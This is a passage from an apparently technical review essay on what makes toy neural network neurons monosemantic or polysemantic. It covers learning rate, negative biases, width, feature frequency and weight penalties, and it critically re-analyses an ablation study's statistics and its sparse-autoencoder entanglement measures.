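On the decoder task, the researchers first varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Networks with low learning rates had many neurons that responded to most of the features. At higher learning rates, more neurons were monosemantic, meaning that they scored above 0.999. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another 5 had two. These 513 monosemantic neurons made up only about half of the layer, so "mostly monosemantic" describes the network's features better than its neurons.

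The paper's text says all these networks reached the same loss, but a figure caption says the more monosemantic ones had a slightly lower loss. The paper doesn't report how much the number of monosemantic neurons varies between runs with the same settings. But the difference in that number between low and high learning rates is large, and it appeared again when the researchers made some features much more frequent than others.

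Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the two kinds of network occupy separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If a path of equal loss connected the two kinds of network, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss had settled, but it mostly didn't. The number did keep rising in networks with unequally frequent features, probably because these networks were still learning rare features that hardly affect the loss. In an online discussion of the paper, Jermyn said that they had not tested the idea directly, and suggested pushing the weights of one network towards those of another and measuring how strong the push has to be before the network switches.

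### How negative biases suppress interference

Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A group between these two had small biases and weights and contributed little to the output.

A negative bias can stop interference from activating a neuron, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each feature's column in P has a length of about 1, and a neuron's input weights match the column of its own feature. When that feature is active, the neuron's input equals the feature's value plus interference from the other active features. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√64, or 0.125, positive or negative. With 8 other features active at random strengths, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Without a bias, interference alone would activate the neuron on about half of all inputs.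 With a negative bias, the neuron activates only when its input is large enough to suggest that its feature is active.

The trained networks behaved this way. In a network trained at the standard frequency, the monosemantic neurons began to respond at a feature value of about 0.4. When each feature was active on only 1 input in 256, interference was weaker, and the neurons began to respond at about 0.3.

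When a feature has two monosemantic neurons, the second improves the output rather than just duplicating the first. With one ReLU neuron, the output for a feature can only be zero up to some point and a straight line after that. The line is a compromise, because a value just above the cutoff may still be interference, while a value near 1 is almost certainly real. A second neuron adds another bend at about 0.8, so the output rises steeply between 0.4 and 0.8 and stays close to the true value above that.

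Negative biases also raise the response score even with the same input weights, which complicates the comparison. In the rough calculation, a neuron without a bias responds to about half of the other 511 features when they appear alone, and it scores about 0.04. With a cutoff at 0.4, it responds to few or none of them and scores close to 1. Real inputs contain several features at once, and interference would then push the neuron's input above 0.4 on about 2.5% of them, although its own feature is present on only 1.6%. Training may produce better weights than this simple match, but other features may still cause many of the weaker activations of a neuron that passes the single-feature test.

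### Why a higher learning rate might produce negative biases

Jermyn and colleagues do not explain the effect of the learning rate, but separate theoretical work suggests a mechanism. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) studied a ReLU network trained to find the sign of the one nonzero feature in a noisy input. A good solution uses a negative bias to block the noise. In their experiment with 200 features, the bias barely moved at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025, but fell noticeably at 0.0025. They gave the smaller steps proportionally more iterations, so the difference isn't due to longer training.

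Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature of the loss is below about 2/η. Where the curvature is higher, each step overshoots the minimum. In this network, the curvature depends on the neurons' average response to noise, which a more negative bias reduces. With large steps, the output weights bounce back and forth while the bias falls, until the curvature is low enough for training to settle. With small steps, training settles with the bias still close to zero. For a simplified version of the network, Ahn and colleagues prove that the switch between these two outcomes occurs at η = 8π/n², which is about 0.0006 for 200 features.

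This could be why higher learning rates produced more negative biases in the decoder, but nobody has shown that it is. Ahn and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a classification loss, while Jermyn and colleagues used squared error and LAMB, an optimiser that rescales the steps for each layer. The simplified network also assigns each neuron to one feature in advance, so it explains the cutoff but not why a neuron would specialise. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) is more relevant to that question. It describes two-layer ReLU networks without biases, trained to imitate a teacher network. Their neurons stayed near their starting weights when the steps were small, but clustered along the directions of the teacher's neurons when the steps were large.

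### Starting with negative biases

Since monosemantic neurons had negative biases, the researchers tried giving every neuron a negative bias from the start. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract 1 from all the small random starting biases. At the standard frequency, the rest of a neuron's input is typically about 0.125 at this stage, so no neuron activates. All the gradients are then zero, and the loss alone cannot change the weights.
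2. Apply weight decay to the biases only. This slowly shrinks them towards zero until some neurons begin to activate, which produces gradients and lets the network start to learn.
3. Switch the decay off for the last half of training, so that the final network is a minimum of the original loss with no penalty.

On the decoder task, this produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, including very low ones. The starting bias made little difference as long as it was more negative than about −√p, where p is the feature frequency. Below that threshold, 30–50% of neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. With starting biases closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly. The method also worked on the re-projector task.

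The absolute-value task was harder. Here the more monosemantic networks had a clearly lower loss, which was a reason to prefer them besides interpretability. But several networks that started with biases of −1 still became largely polysemantic, and the method needed either a higher learning rate or slower decay. The researchers suspect that the network learns this task more slowly, so the biases pass through the useful range before the neurons have specialised. Slower decay solves this but makes training runs very long. In preliminary experiments, they instead added a penalty that pulled biases towards a negative value throughout training. This gave more monosemantic networks than starting the biases at zero, but they hadn't worked out how strong the penalty should be.

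The activation function mattered too. With GELU, a very negative starting bias was no longer enough. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a bias of about −1, close to the lowest point of the GELU curve, and the peak moved slightly with the learning rate. The initial weights also had to be small enough for the bias to dominate at first. With SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, the networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without clear results.

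### Width

Jermyn and colleagues trained decoders with different numbers of neurons, starting the biases either near zero or near −1. The loss fell as the layer widened, then levelled off once there were more neurons than features. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature. The researchers suspect that longer training would have raised this share in the widest networks.

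The effect of the negative starting bias on the loss depended on the layer's width. With 16 to 128 neurons, it made no visible difference. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss, and with more than 512 they had a slightly lower one. The paper's claim that extra monosemanticity does not increase the loss, even with fewer neurons than features, therefore holds for the narrowest layers but not quite for those with 256 to 512 neurons. The researchers tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons.

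A reader of the paper doubted that real networks ever have more neurons than features. Jermyn also expected features to outnumber neurons in practice, but thought networks might have more neurons than *important* features if each neuron took less compute to run. The paper had tested removing random connections before training to reduce this compute, but even modest removal raised the loss substantially. Jermyn later reported better preliminary results from removing the smallest weights during training and replacing them with new connections.

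*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reduces the width of a layer in a network that learned its features from text. It compresses 8,192 neurons, of which only a few are active at a time, into a dense layer of 1,024. The narrow layer reproduced the wide one's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. A layer can therefore compute nearly the same function with an eighth of the neurons, as it must if polysemanticity is a form of compression.

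### Feature frequency

The decoder had the most monosemantic neurons when each feature was active on about 1 input in 32. It had fewer at much lower frequencies, partly because of the bias method. Each feature appeared so rarely that the biases had mostly decayed before the network learned anything, and slower decay brought back many of the monosemantic neurons.

Higher frequencies caused a different problem. Monosemantic neurons gradually became rarer as p, the probability that a feature is active, rose above 1/32. Almost none were left at about 1/4, when an average input contains 128 active features. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from fewer measurements, exact recovery of n features needs a number of inputs that grows like np log(1/p). For 512 features this expression is about 33 at p = 1/64, 55 at 1/32 and 89 at 1/16, and the network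 has 64 inputs. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so its close agreement with the results may be luck. Adding neurons would probably not prevent the decline, because the network has too few inputs.

### The neurons that stay polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic decoders kept a small group of neurons that responded to most features. With 64 inputs, 65 neurons had positive biases at every learning rate. With 32 and 128 inputs, the counts were 33 and 130.

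The number of these neurons follows the size of the input because they work together as a linear map. Their positive biases keep them in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading from the features through these neurons to the output, the result was close to a projection onto 64 of the 512 dimensions. Its singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) were all either about 0 or between 0.99 and 1.03. A linear map of 64 inputs can't have a rank higher than 64, so more neurons of this kind would add nothing. The researchers don't know why there is usually one more neuron than needed.

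When one feature is active, this group adds between 0.09 and 0.16 times the feature's value to the output for that feature. A projection onto 64 of 512 dimensions would add 64/512, or 0.125, on average. Jermyn and colleagues interpret this contribution as a correction for uncertainty. A small input is probably interference, but the feature might be present, so the best guess is slightly above zero.

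These neurons don't fit easily into either kind of polysemanticity. The layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so the sharing isn't necessary in the usual sense. But it isn't an accident of the starting weights either, since every run has the same amount of it and it seems to lower the loss. As in Plettscher's networks, the narrow input limits how selective a neuron in its linear range can be. Here, such a neuron must respond to at least 449 of the 512 features.

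The networks trained with a low learning rate have far more of these broadly responsive neurons, and the researchers could not work out what algorithm these networks implement.

### Why a sparsity penalty doesn't leave colliding pairs here

The best L1 penalty on the hidden activations made decoders about as monosemantic as the bias method did. The paper's text says that the runs with a penalty started with biases near zero, but its settings table lists −1. If the table is right, the comparison doesn't show what the penalty can do by itself.

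In Lecomte and colleagues' model, an L1 penalty leaves about n²/(4m) shared neurons, where n is the number of features and m the number of neurons. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, that would be 64 neurons with two features each, and avoiding such pairs would take about 65,000 neurons. With 1,024 neurons, the decoder gave nearly all of its features their own neuron.

The ReLU on the hidden layer is probably part of the explanation. The pairs in Lecomte and colleagues' model have opposite signs, and their linear hidden neurons can transmit both. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for the feature with the negative weight, so that feature has to use another neuron. Two features can still share a ReLU neuron if both weights are positive, but then the output layer can't distinguish them. When either is active at full strength, the readout's best output is 1/2 for both, which gives a squared error of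 1/2. Moving one feature to a free neuron would remove that error, so the loss pushes the features onto separate neurons even if they never occur together.

This explains the absence of pairs, but a ReLU doesn't prevent polysemanticity by itself. The low-learning-rate networks had the same ReLU, and most of their neurons responded to many features. A plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages codes spread over many neurons, as it does in Lecomte and colleagues' model, and the ReLU then rules out the opposite-sign pairs that would otherwise remain. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their model, with everything else unchanged, would test this directly.

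Another difference is that features in the decoder can occur together, which makes sharing a neuron more harmful. This seems less important because, although an average input contains eight active features, when one feature is active, any given other feature is active only 1 time in 64. If co-occurrence kept features in separate neurons, making features more frequent should have produced more monosemantic neurons, but above a frequency of 1/32 it produced fewer. The experiment isn't a clean test, though, because higher frequency also increases interference in the compressed input.

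In sparse autoencoders, co-occurrence can even favour sharing units between features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives an example with four features, each active 20% of the time, and a sparse autoencoder with three units, of which at most two can be active. The autoencoder's directions were nearly monosemantic at first, but training rotated them into mixtures of features. A monosemantic start therefore does not last if mixing lowers the loss. The negative starting bias may work on the decoder task because monosemantic and mixed solutions have nearly the same loss there.

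### Later work on language models

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments, although the code is public. The most important follow-up is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included Jermyn and Schiefer. After several attempts, the team concluded that training language models to have only monosemantic neurons was "more fundamentally non-viable" than they had thought. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which removed superposition, individual neurons were still polysemantic.

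They explain this with an example of one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature determines which of four words comes next. Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts one word perfectly and splits its probability evenly among the other three the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If two features share the neuron, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

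With squared error, the two options tie. In the first, the network gives each of the three remaining words a probability of 1/3, so its error is 2/3 on three-quarters of inputs and 1/2 on average. In the second, the error is 1/2 on every input. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can give such ties, and that it can favour the monosemantic solution when some features matter more than others. The equal losses in the decoder may therefore depend partly on its loss function. The example has fewer neurons than features, so it doesn't contradict the results for wide layers, but most researchers expect language models to have fewer neurons than features too.

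The link between negative biases and monosemantic neurons has some support in real language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined neurons that behave alike in models trained from different random starting weights. Compared with others in the same layer, these neurons usually had large negative biases, were active less often and had a few very strong activations, as expected of monosemantic neurons. This correlation in trained models doesn't show that a negative starting bias would have produced more such neurons.

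More recent work often applies similar ideas to sparse autoencoders instead of the network. Jermyn and colleagues had tried adjusting each neuron's bias according to how often it activates, but this did no better than simple decay. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a related method to train sparse autoencoders, with different target activation frequencies for different groups of units. *MonoLoss* (2026) proposes a training objective for monosemanticity itself, arguing that the usual combination of reconstruction and sparsity promotes it only indirectly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes designing networks with more accessible features as a still-active approach.

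## Do weight penalties, initialisation and activation functions change entanglement?

Jermyn and colleagues tried penalties on activations and biases, but people who train neural networks more often penalise the weights. One small experiment, published on a researcher's personal website without peer review, measured entanglement under L1 and L2 weight penalties. It also varied the starting weights, the activation function and the noise during training. Its headline result was that L2 reduced entanglement by 17.9% compared with L1, but that comparison also changed the activation function. The effect of L2 alone looks less than half as large.

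### The ablation study

The experiment is an ablation study, which changes parts of a training method to find out what each contributes. The network takes 8 features as input and has three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, followed by 8 outputs. The features form three groups, and those in the same group have a 60% chance of being active together. On average, half of the features are active in a sample. The network is trained to output nonlinear combinations of the features, including products, sines and terms that mix groups.

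The researcher assumes that 12 neurons are more than enough for 8 features, so any sharing of neurons must come from training. This assumption is less certain here than in the autoencoder of Lecomte and colleagues, because a network that computes products and sines may have to represent intermediate quantities as well as the 8 inputs, and some of the sharing could be necessary.

The study varied four choices:

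- The starting weights were either independent normal draws or orthogonal.
- The noise added to the hidden layer was either uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 or heavy-tailed, from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.
- The penalty on the weights was L1 or L2.
- The activation function was ReLU or GELU.

These choices allow 16 combinations. The researcher trained 8 of them, with 10 random seeds each.

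After training each network, the researcher trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 units on its 12 hidden activations. The SAE had its own L1 penalty, which was the same in all settings. At first, every SAE unit stayed at zero on every input. The researcher then lowered the SAE's penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001, normalised the activations, gave the units positive starting biases, let them pass a small fraction of negative inputs, and trained for longer. With these changes, 42–49% of the units were active on a typical input.

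The two main measures compare the SAE's dictionary directions, d₁ to d₁₆. MACS, the mean absolute cosine similarity, is the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of different directions. The other measure, which the study calls Interference, weights the squared cosines by importance:

Interference = Σᵢ≠ⱼ IᵢIⱼ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ).

Lower values mean that the dictionary directions are closer to perpendicular, but we may not be able to infer anything from this about the network's own features.

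The importance weights are defined for the 8 features, but the interference sum runs over 16 SAE units, and the write-up does not explain how it matched the two. The reported values are roughly what results from weighting the units 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, in order of their position in the SAE. If the study calculated them that way, the weights do not reflect feature importance, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Interference would then be little more than the average squared cosine multiplied by about 61.

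The eight settings gave these averages:

| Setting | Starting weights | Noise | Penalty | Activation | MACS | Interference | Change from setting 1 | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Uniform | L1 | ReLU | 0.295 | 8.70 | – | 0.0122 |
| 2 | Orthogonal | Uniform | L1 | ReLU | 0.284 | 8.11 | −6.8% | 0.0044 |
| 3 | Random | Heavy-tailed | L1 | ReLU | 0.306 | 9.11 | +4.7% | 0.0133 |
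| 4 | Random | Uniform | L2 | GELU | 0.263 | 7.14 | −17.9% | 0.0024 |
| 5 | Orthogonal | Uniform | L2 | GELU | 0.252 | 6.49 | −25.4% | 0.0020 |
| 6 | Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | L1 | ReLU | 0.285 | 8.30 | −4.6% | 0.0045 |
| 7 | Random | Heavy-tailed | L2 | ReLU | 0.284 | 8.35 | −4.1% | 0.0032 |
| 8 | Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | L2 | GELU | 0.249 | 6.37 | −26.8% | 0.0021 |

### How much of the reduction comes from L2?

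The headline compares settings 1 and 4, which differ in both the penalty and the activation function. The write-up mentions the switch to GELU but still attributes the whole reduction to L2. To estimate the effect of one choice, we need two settings that differ in nothing else, and the table contains seven such pairs:

| What changed | Settings | Change in Interference | Change in MACS |
|---|---|---|---|
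| L1 to L2 | 3 and 7 | −8.3% | −7% |
| Random to orthogonal | 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −4% |
| Random to orthogonal | 3 and 6 | −8.9% | −7% |
| Random to orthogonal | 4 and 5 | −9.1% | −4% |
| Uniform to heavy-tailed noise | 1 and 3 | +4.7% | +4% |
| Uniform to heavy-tailed noise | 2 and 6 | +2.3% | 0% |
| Uniform to heavy-tailed noise | 5 and 8 | −1.8% | −1% |

The only clean comparison of the penalties gives a reduction of about 8%. It used networks with heavy-tailed noise, and the effect might differ with uniform noise.

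No pair of settings isolates the effect of GELU, but settings 4 and 7 allow a rough estimate. They have the same starting weights and penalty, but setting 4 has GELU and uniform noise instead of ReLU and heavy-tailed noise, and its Interference is about 14% lower. In the other pairs, changing only the noise changed Interference by between −1.8% and +4.7%. If the effects simply combine, GELU lowers Interference by roughly 10–16%, which is more than L2 does. This estimate depends heavily on setting 7, the only L2 setting with ReLU. None of the eight settings combined random starting weights, uniform noise, L2 and ReLU, which would have separated the two changes in the headline result.

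The write-up also reports that L2 settings "consistently" had lower Interference than L1 settings, but setting 7, which used L2, had an Interference of 8.35, higher than both L1 settings with orthogonal starting weights.

### Were the penalties equally strong?

The strengths of L1 and L2 penalties are not directly comparable, so a fair comparison needs several strengths of each, or at least strengths that affect the training error equally. The study used one strength for each and lists testing a range of strengths as future work. Its list of settings gives 0.0001 for the L2 penalty but no value for L1.

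L1 and L2 penalties can differ in strength even when they have the same coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.0001 and a weight of 0.3, the gradient of the L2 penalty is 0.00003 in the usual implementation. The gradient of the L1 penalty is 0.0001, more than three times as large, and the ratio is larger for smaller weights.

The training errors suggest that L1 did constrain the networks more. In the clean pair, the error was 0.0133 with L1 and 0.0032 with L2. The researcher thinks L1 left the networks stuck in poor local minima. This may be partly right, because L1 networks with orthogonal starting weights reached an error of about 0.0045. If the penalty's strength alone had set the error, the starting weights shouldn't have mattered so much. But too strong a penalty would also raise the error, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

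Across all eight settings, Interference rises with training error (rank correlation about 0.9), and the settings that fitted the task worst also had the most parallel dictionary directions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls for research on the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity. These results show no sign of one, but because the correlation is so strong, the overlap measures may partly reflect how well each network learned its task.

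A strong L1 penalty could also raise both measures without making any two features share a neuron. L1 drives many weights to exactly zero, so it can switch neurons off. The activations then occupy fewer dimensions, and the SAE has to fit its 16 directions into a smaller space. For random directions in r dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/r. Going from 12 active neurons to 10 would raise it from 0.083 to 0.1, a 20% increase, which is about the whole difference between settings 1 and 4. A count of the active neurons in each network would show whether this happened, but the write-up does not give one.

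### Recalculating the statistics

For Interference in settings 1 and 4, the researcher reports t = 2.8, p < 0.01 and an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 1.5–1.6. The t statistic is the difference between two means divided by its standard error, and d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. With 10 seeds on each side, these numbers are tied together. A t of 2.8 gives p ≈ 0.012, and

d = t × √(2/10) ≈ 1.25.

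For MACS, the reported t of 2.1 gives d ≈ 0.94 and p ≈ 0.05, rather than the reported p of 0.04. These differences are small, but the study compared seven settings with the baseline. A standard correction for seven comparisons requires p < 0.007, which the headline result doesn't meet.

The write-up gives the same t = 2.8 for setting 8, where the difference from the baseline is 1.5 times as large. That t-value would require Interference in setting 8 to have a standard deviation of about 34% of its mean, but the write-up reports standard deviations of 9–23% of the mean across settings. At least one of the reported numbers must therefore be wrong.

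The clean pairs are even less certain. In the baseline, Interference had a standard deviation of 1.45 between seeds. If the other settings varied about as much, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 0.65. The clean L2 effect is 0.76, which gives p ≈ 0.26. L2 may well have lowered Interference, but ten seeds are too few to tell.

### Orthogonal starting weights and noise

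The evidence for orthogonal starting weights is somewhat better, because three separate pairs all show a reduction of 7–9%. The average reduction, 0.68, is about 1.8 standard errors from zero by the same estimate of the spread. The effect is still small, and what the measure means is uncertain.

The researcher chose orthogonal starting weights to reduce the number of features that initially collide, but orthogonal directions can still collide on a neuron. For example, (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.7, 0.5, 0.48) are orthogonal, yet both have their largest weight in magnitude on the first neuron. Those two weights have opposite signs, so this is the benign collision that *Incidental polysemanticity* describes. In a wide layer, random directions are already nearly orthogonal, so making them exactly orthogonal has little effect on which neuron has the largest weight. Orthogonal starting weights should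 therefore leave the number of shared neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' model at roughly n²/4m.

The researcher recommends combining orthogonal starting weights with L2 and never with L1 alone, because the SAE's reconstruction error was very unstable in setting 6 (mean 4.17, standard deviation 4.62). The researcher takes this as a sign that training ends up in one of two states, but one or two bad SAE runs out of ten could also produce a standard deviation larger than the mean. On the study's own measures of entanglement, orthogonal weights helped about as much with L1 as with L2. With L1, they also cut the training error by about two-thirds.

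Heavy-tailed noise had no clear effect. The three differences in Interference, +0.41, +0.19 and −0.12, are all smaller than the estimated standard error. The researcher concludes that this noise does harm with L1 and helps slightly with L2, but differences of this size could easily be chance. The two kinds of noise may also have differed in strength. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058. If the study multiplied the t-distribution by its stated noise level of 0.1, the heavy-tailed noise had a standard deviation of 0.17, three times as much.

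### Does the result confirm the collision account?

The researcher presents the result as confirmation of Lecomte and colleagues' theory, in which L1 leaves one neuron representing each feature. According to the write-up, L1 makes neurons compete until a few of them represent several features each, whereas L2 lets many neurons specialise.

*Incidental polysemanticity* applies an L1 penalty to the hidden activations and does not compare it with L2. This amounts to penalising the weights, but only because the model is so simple. In a network with three hidden layers, a neuron with small weights can still be active on most inputs, and one with large weights can be inactive on most.

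We can work out what an L2 penalty would do in Lecomte and colleagues' model. Without interference, and after rescaling the penalty strength μ to absorb constants, a single weight changes at the rate

d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² − μ)|Wᵢₖ|.

The factor in brackets is the same for every weight in the direction, so all of them grow or shrink by the same proportion. As without a penalty, each feature remains spread over all the neurons rather than becoming concentrated in one.

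As in the earlier comparison between networks with and without an L1 penalty, L2 therefore gives more mixed neurons than L1 but about the same total squared overlap. The mean absolute cosine is higher with L2, because many small overlaps raise it more than a few complete ones do. In a wide layer of m neurons, it is about 1/(2m) with L1 and 0.4/√m with L2, or about 0.002 and 0.025 for 256 neurons.

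So the theory predicts no difference in squared cosines and a lower mean absolute cosine for L1, the opposite of what the ablation study found. These estimates hold only for wide layers and inputs with one active feature, so the study doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't confirm it either.

The study's measurements also don't test the proposed mechanism, that L1 makes a few neurons represent several features each. The reported fraction of active units describes the SAE, not the network, and it was almost the same for L1 and L2. Since the 8 features are the network's inputs, the researcher could have switched them on one at a time and recorded every neuron's response. A useful repetition would do this in ReLU networks that reach the same training error with L1 and L2 penalties.

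### Weight decay when features outnumber dimensions

Stronger evidence that a weight penalty can change superposition comes from a different setting. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (NeurIPS 2025, oral presentation), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used weight decay to set the degree of superposition in the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues.

Their main set of networks has 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions, with an average of one active feature per input. The researchers trained networks at ten decay strengths γ from −1 to 1, and at 17 levels of inequality between feature frequencies. A positive γ shrinks every feature direction by the same small proportion at each training step. A negative γ pulls each direction towards a length of 1, rather than simply enlarging the weights.

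A feature counted as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. With small or negative weight decay, the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features along overlapping directions. With strong decay, they represented about as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. The lengths were close to either 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. This pattern held across the frequency distributions.

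Less overlap in these networks therefore does mean fewer features kept. A simplified calculation shows why the rare ones go first. Suppose a feature doesn't interfere with any other and is active with probability p, with a random value between 0 and 2. Without a bias, and with a plain L2 penalty of strength μ, its share of the cost is

(4/3)p(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + μ‖Wᵢ‖².

This is lowest at ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1 − 3μ/(8p), or at zero if that expression is negative. The penalty is the same for every feature, but the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to its frequency, so the optimal weight is zero for any feature with a frequency below 3μ/8. The researchers' optimiser rescales its steps, so this threshold does not apply exactly, and the trained networks divided features more sharply into kept and dropped.

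Dropping features can increase the loss substantially. Suppose each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in a language. If a network with 100 dimensions keeps only the 100 most frequent of 1,000 features, the 900 it drops account for about 31% of all feature occurrences. The paper's formula then gives a loss of about 0.41, compared with roughly 1.3 if the network represented nothing.

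Weight decay removed overlap most cleanly at about 0.5, where the networks came closest to keeping exactly the m most frequent features. Weaker decay could leave some superposition, and with stronger decay, networks also dropped features they had room for. When features were sparse, networks with strong superposition usually had much lower losses than those without it. The researchers suggest that encouraging superposition might let smaller models match larger ones, but acknowledge that this could make models harder to interpret.

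Dropped features probably don't explain the L2 result in the ablation study. The study's features are active half of the time, its L2 penalty is weak, and its L2 networks had lower training errors than its L1 networks. But MACS and Interference couldn't have revealed a loss of features, because an SAE dictionary has 16 directions however many features the network represents. Any report that a penalty lowered overlap should therefore also state how accurately each feature can still be recovered.

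### When weight decay increases sharing

The features in Liu, Liu and Gore's networks are independent. When features are correlated, weight decay can have the opposite effect. Prieto and colleagues report that it favours solutions in which related features share a few dimensions, because these reconstruct the input well with smaller weights than solutions that filter out interference for each feature separately. When they used weight decay to train autoencoders on word occurrences, related words formed visible clusters over a wider range of layer sizes.

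The simplest case is a toy autoencoder with two hidden dimensions and two features that always have the same value. If each feature has its own dimension, each needs a weight of 1, and the squared weights add up to 2. If both lie along the same dimension, each needs a weight of only 0.71, because each feature's output also receives the other's contribution, and the squared weights add up to 1. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so an L2 penalty favours sharing even though a second dimension is available. An L1 penalty also favours sharing, but less strongly, since the sum of the absolute weights falls only from 2 to 1.41.

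The features in the ablation study are correlated within their groups, so this effect would tend to make L2 increase overlap there. But the outputs in that study are nonlinear combinations of the inputs rather than copies of them, so the toy case gives no reliable prediction for the study.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also found that weight decay made solutions more compact, meaning that they needed fewer principal components, or main directions of variation. The networks learned two or three tasks at once and showed grokking, in which a network generalises some time after memorising its training data. With decay strengths between 0.1 and 1, solutions typically needed 5–8 components for two tasks and 4–6 for three. Weaker decay raised both numbers.

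This need not contradict the finding that weight decay removes superposition, because the two results concern different quantities. The grokking study counted directions in the space of weights, while Liu, Liu and Gore counted features in the hidden activations. The networks could also reduce their weights in different ways. An autoencoder with 1,000 features can drop the rare ones with little increase in error, and the remaining features then need not overlap. A network that has to solve two or three tasks can't drop one without failing it, so it can only reduce its weights by fitting the same tasks into fewer directions.

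## How reliable are entanglement measures taken from sparse autoencoders and other stand-ins?

The ablation study's main measure, MACS, is the mean absolute cosine between dictionary directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is only a proxy for entanglement in the network. To interpret it, we first need to know its value for directions unrelated to the network.

### The chance level of MACS

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of

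E|cos| = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d + 1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πd)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For the 12 activations in the ablation study, the exact value is 0.235. The eight settings had MACS values between 0.249 and 0.306, so all their dictionaries overlapped slightly more than random directions would. An SAE whose directions had never moved from their random starting values would have scored better than any of them.

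MACS can fall below the chance level. A dictionary of the 12 neuron axes, with four of them repeated, would have a MACS of 0.033. But in the study's main comparison, MACS fell from 0.295 to 0.263, which is about halfway to the chance level. That drop could mean that the features became cleaner, or just that the dictionary became more random.

Chance could even account for the differences between settings, if the activations occupied fewer dimensions in some of them:

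| Dimensions occupied | MACS of random directions |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.313 |
| 8 | 0.291 |
| 9 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.259 |
| 11 | 0.246 |
| 12 | 0.235 |

All eight reported values fall within this range. The value for 8 dimensions is a particular problem for the study. A perfectly monosemantic network could put its 8 features on 8 neurons and leave the other four unused. Its activations would then occupy 8 dimensions, and random dictionary directions within them would have a MACS of 0.291, close to the 0.295 of the baseline that the study treats as entangled.

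The study also reports a calibrated version of MACS. It compares each dictionary with 200 random permutations, expresses the difference in standard deviations and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference. The baseline scored 0.51, about 0.03 standard deviations above the permuted dictionaries. The write-up does not specify what it permuted, but if it shuffled the entries within each direction, the overlap above 0.235 comes from the sizes and signs of those entries rather than from how they line up across neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the write-up's claim that important features are systematically entangled in the baseline.

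### Did the SAE describe the network?

Dictionary directions are informative about a network only if the SAE reconstructs its activations reasonably well. The study rescaled each activation to mean 0 and variance 1, and reported an average mean squared error of 0.93 in the baseline and 1.44 in the L2 and GELU setting of the headline comparison. If it averaged the squared error over the 12 activations, as "mean squared error" normally implies, an SAE that always output the mean would have an error of 1. The baseline SAEs would then explain about 7% of the variance on average, and the L2 and GELU SAEs would do worse than always outputting the mean. If the study instead summed the 12 errors, always outputting the mean would give an error of 12, and the same SAEs would explain about 92% and 88% of the variance. The study's public code should show which reading is right.

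On the first reading, an average error of 1.44 is suspicious. An SAE with a bias on its output can reach an error of 1 by switching off every unit, so training should not end with a higher error. Either some training runs failed or the study calculated the reported error on a different scale from the one used in training. The baseline error also had a standard deviation of 0.98 between seeds, which is larger than its mean. Some of the ten SAEs may therefore have fitted well and others very badly, and an average MACS combines the two.

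The SAE's code was not very sparse either. About 7 of its 16 units were active on a typical input, although only 4 of the 8 features were active on average. Many sets of directions could reconstruct the same activations, and an SAE relies on sparsity to select one. With 7 active units and 12 activations to reconstruct, sparsity does little to narrow the choice.

The study's second measure, Interference, has another problem, because it apparently weights the SAE units by their arbitrary order. If so, chance alone would give a value of about 5.1, compared with the reported values of 6.4 to 9.1. It would be better to weight each unit by the importance of the feature it tracks most closely. The researcher knew all 8 features, so this would only have required correlating each unit's activation with each feature. The same correlations would have shown whether the SAE had found the features.

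### The SAE's own training choices

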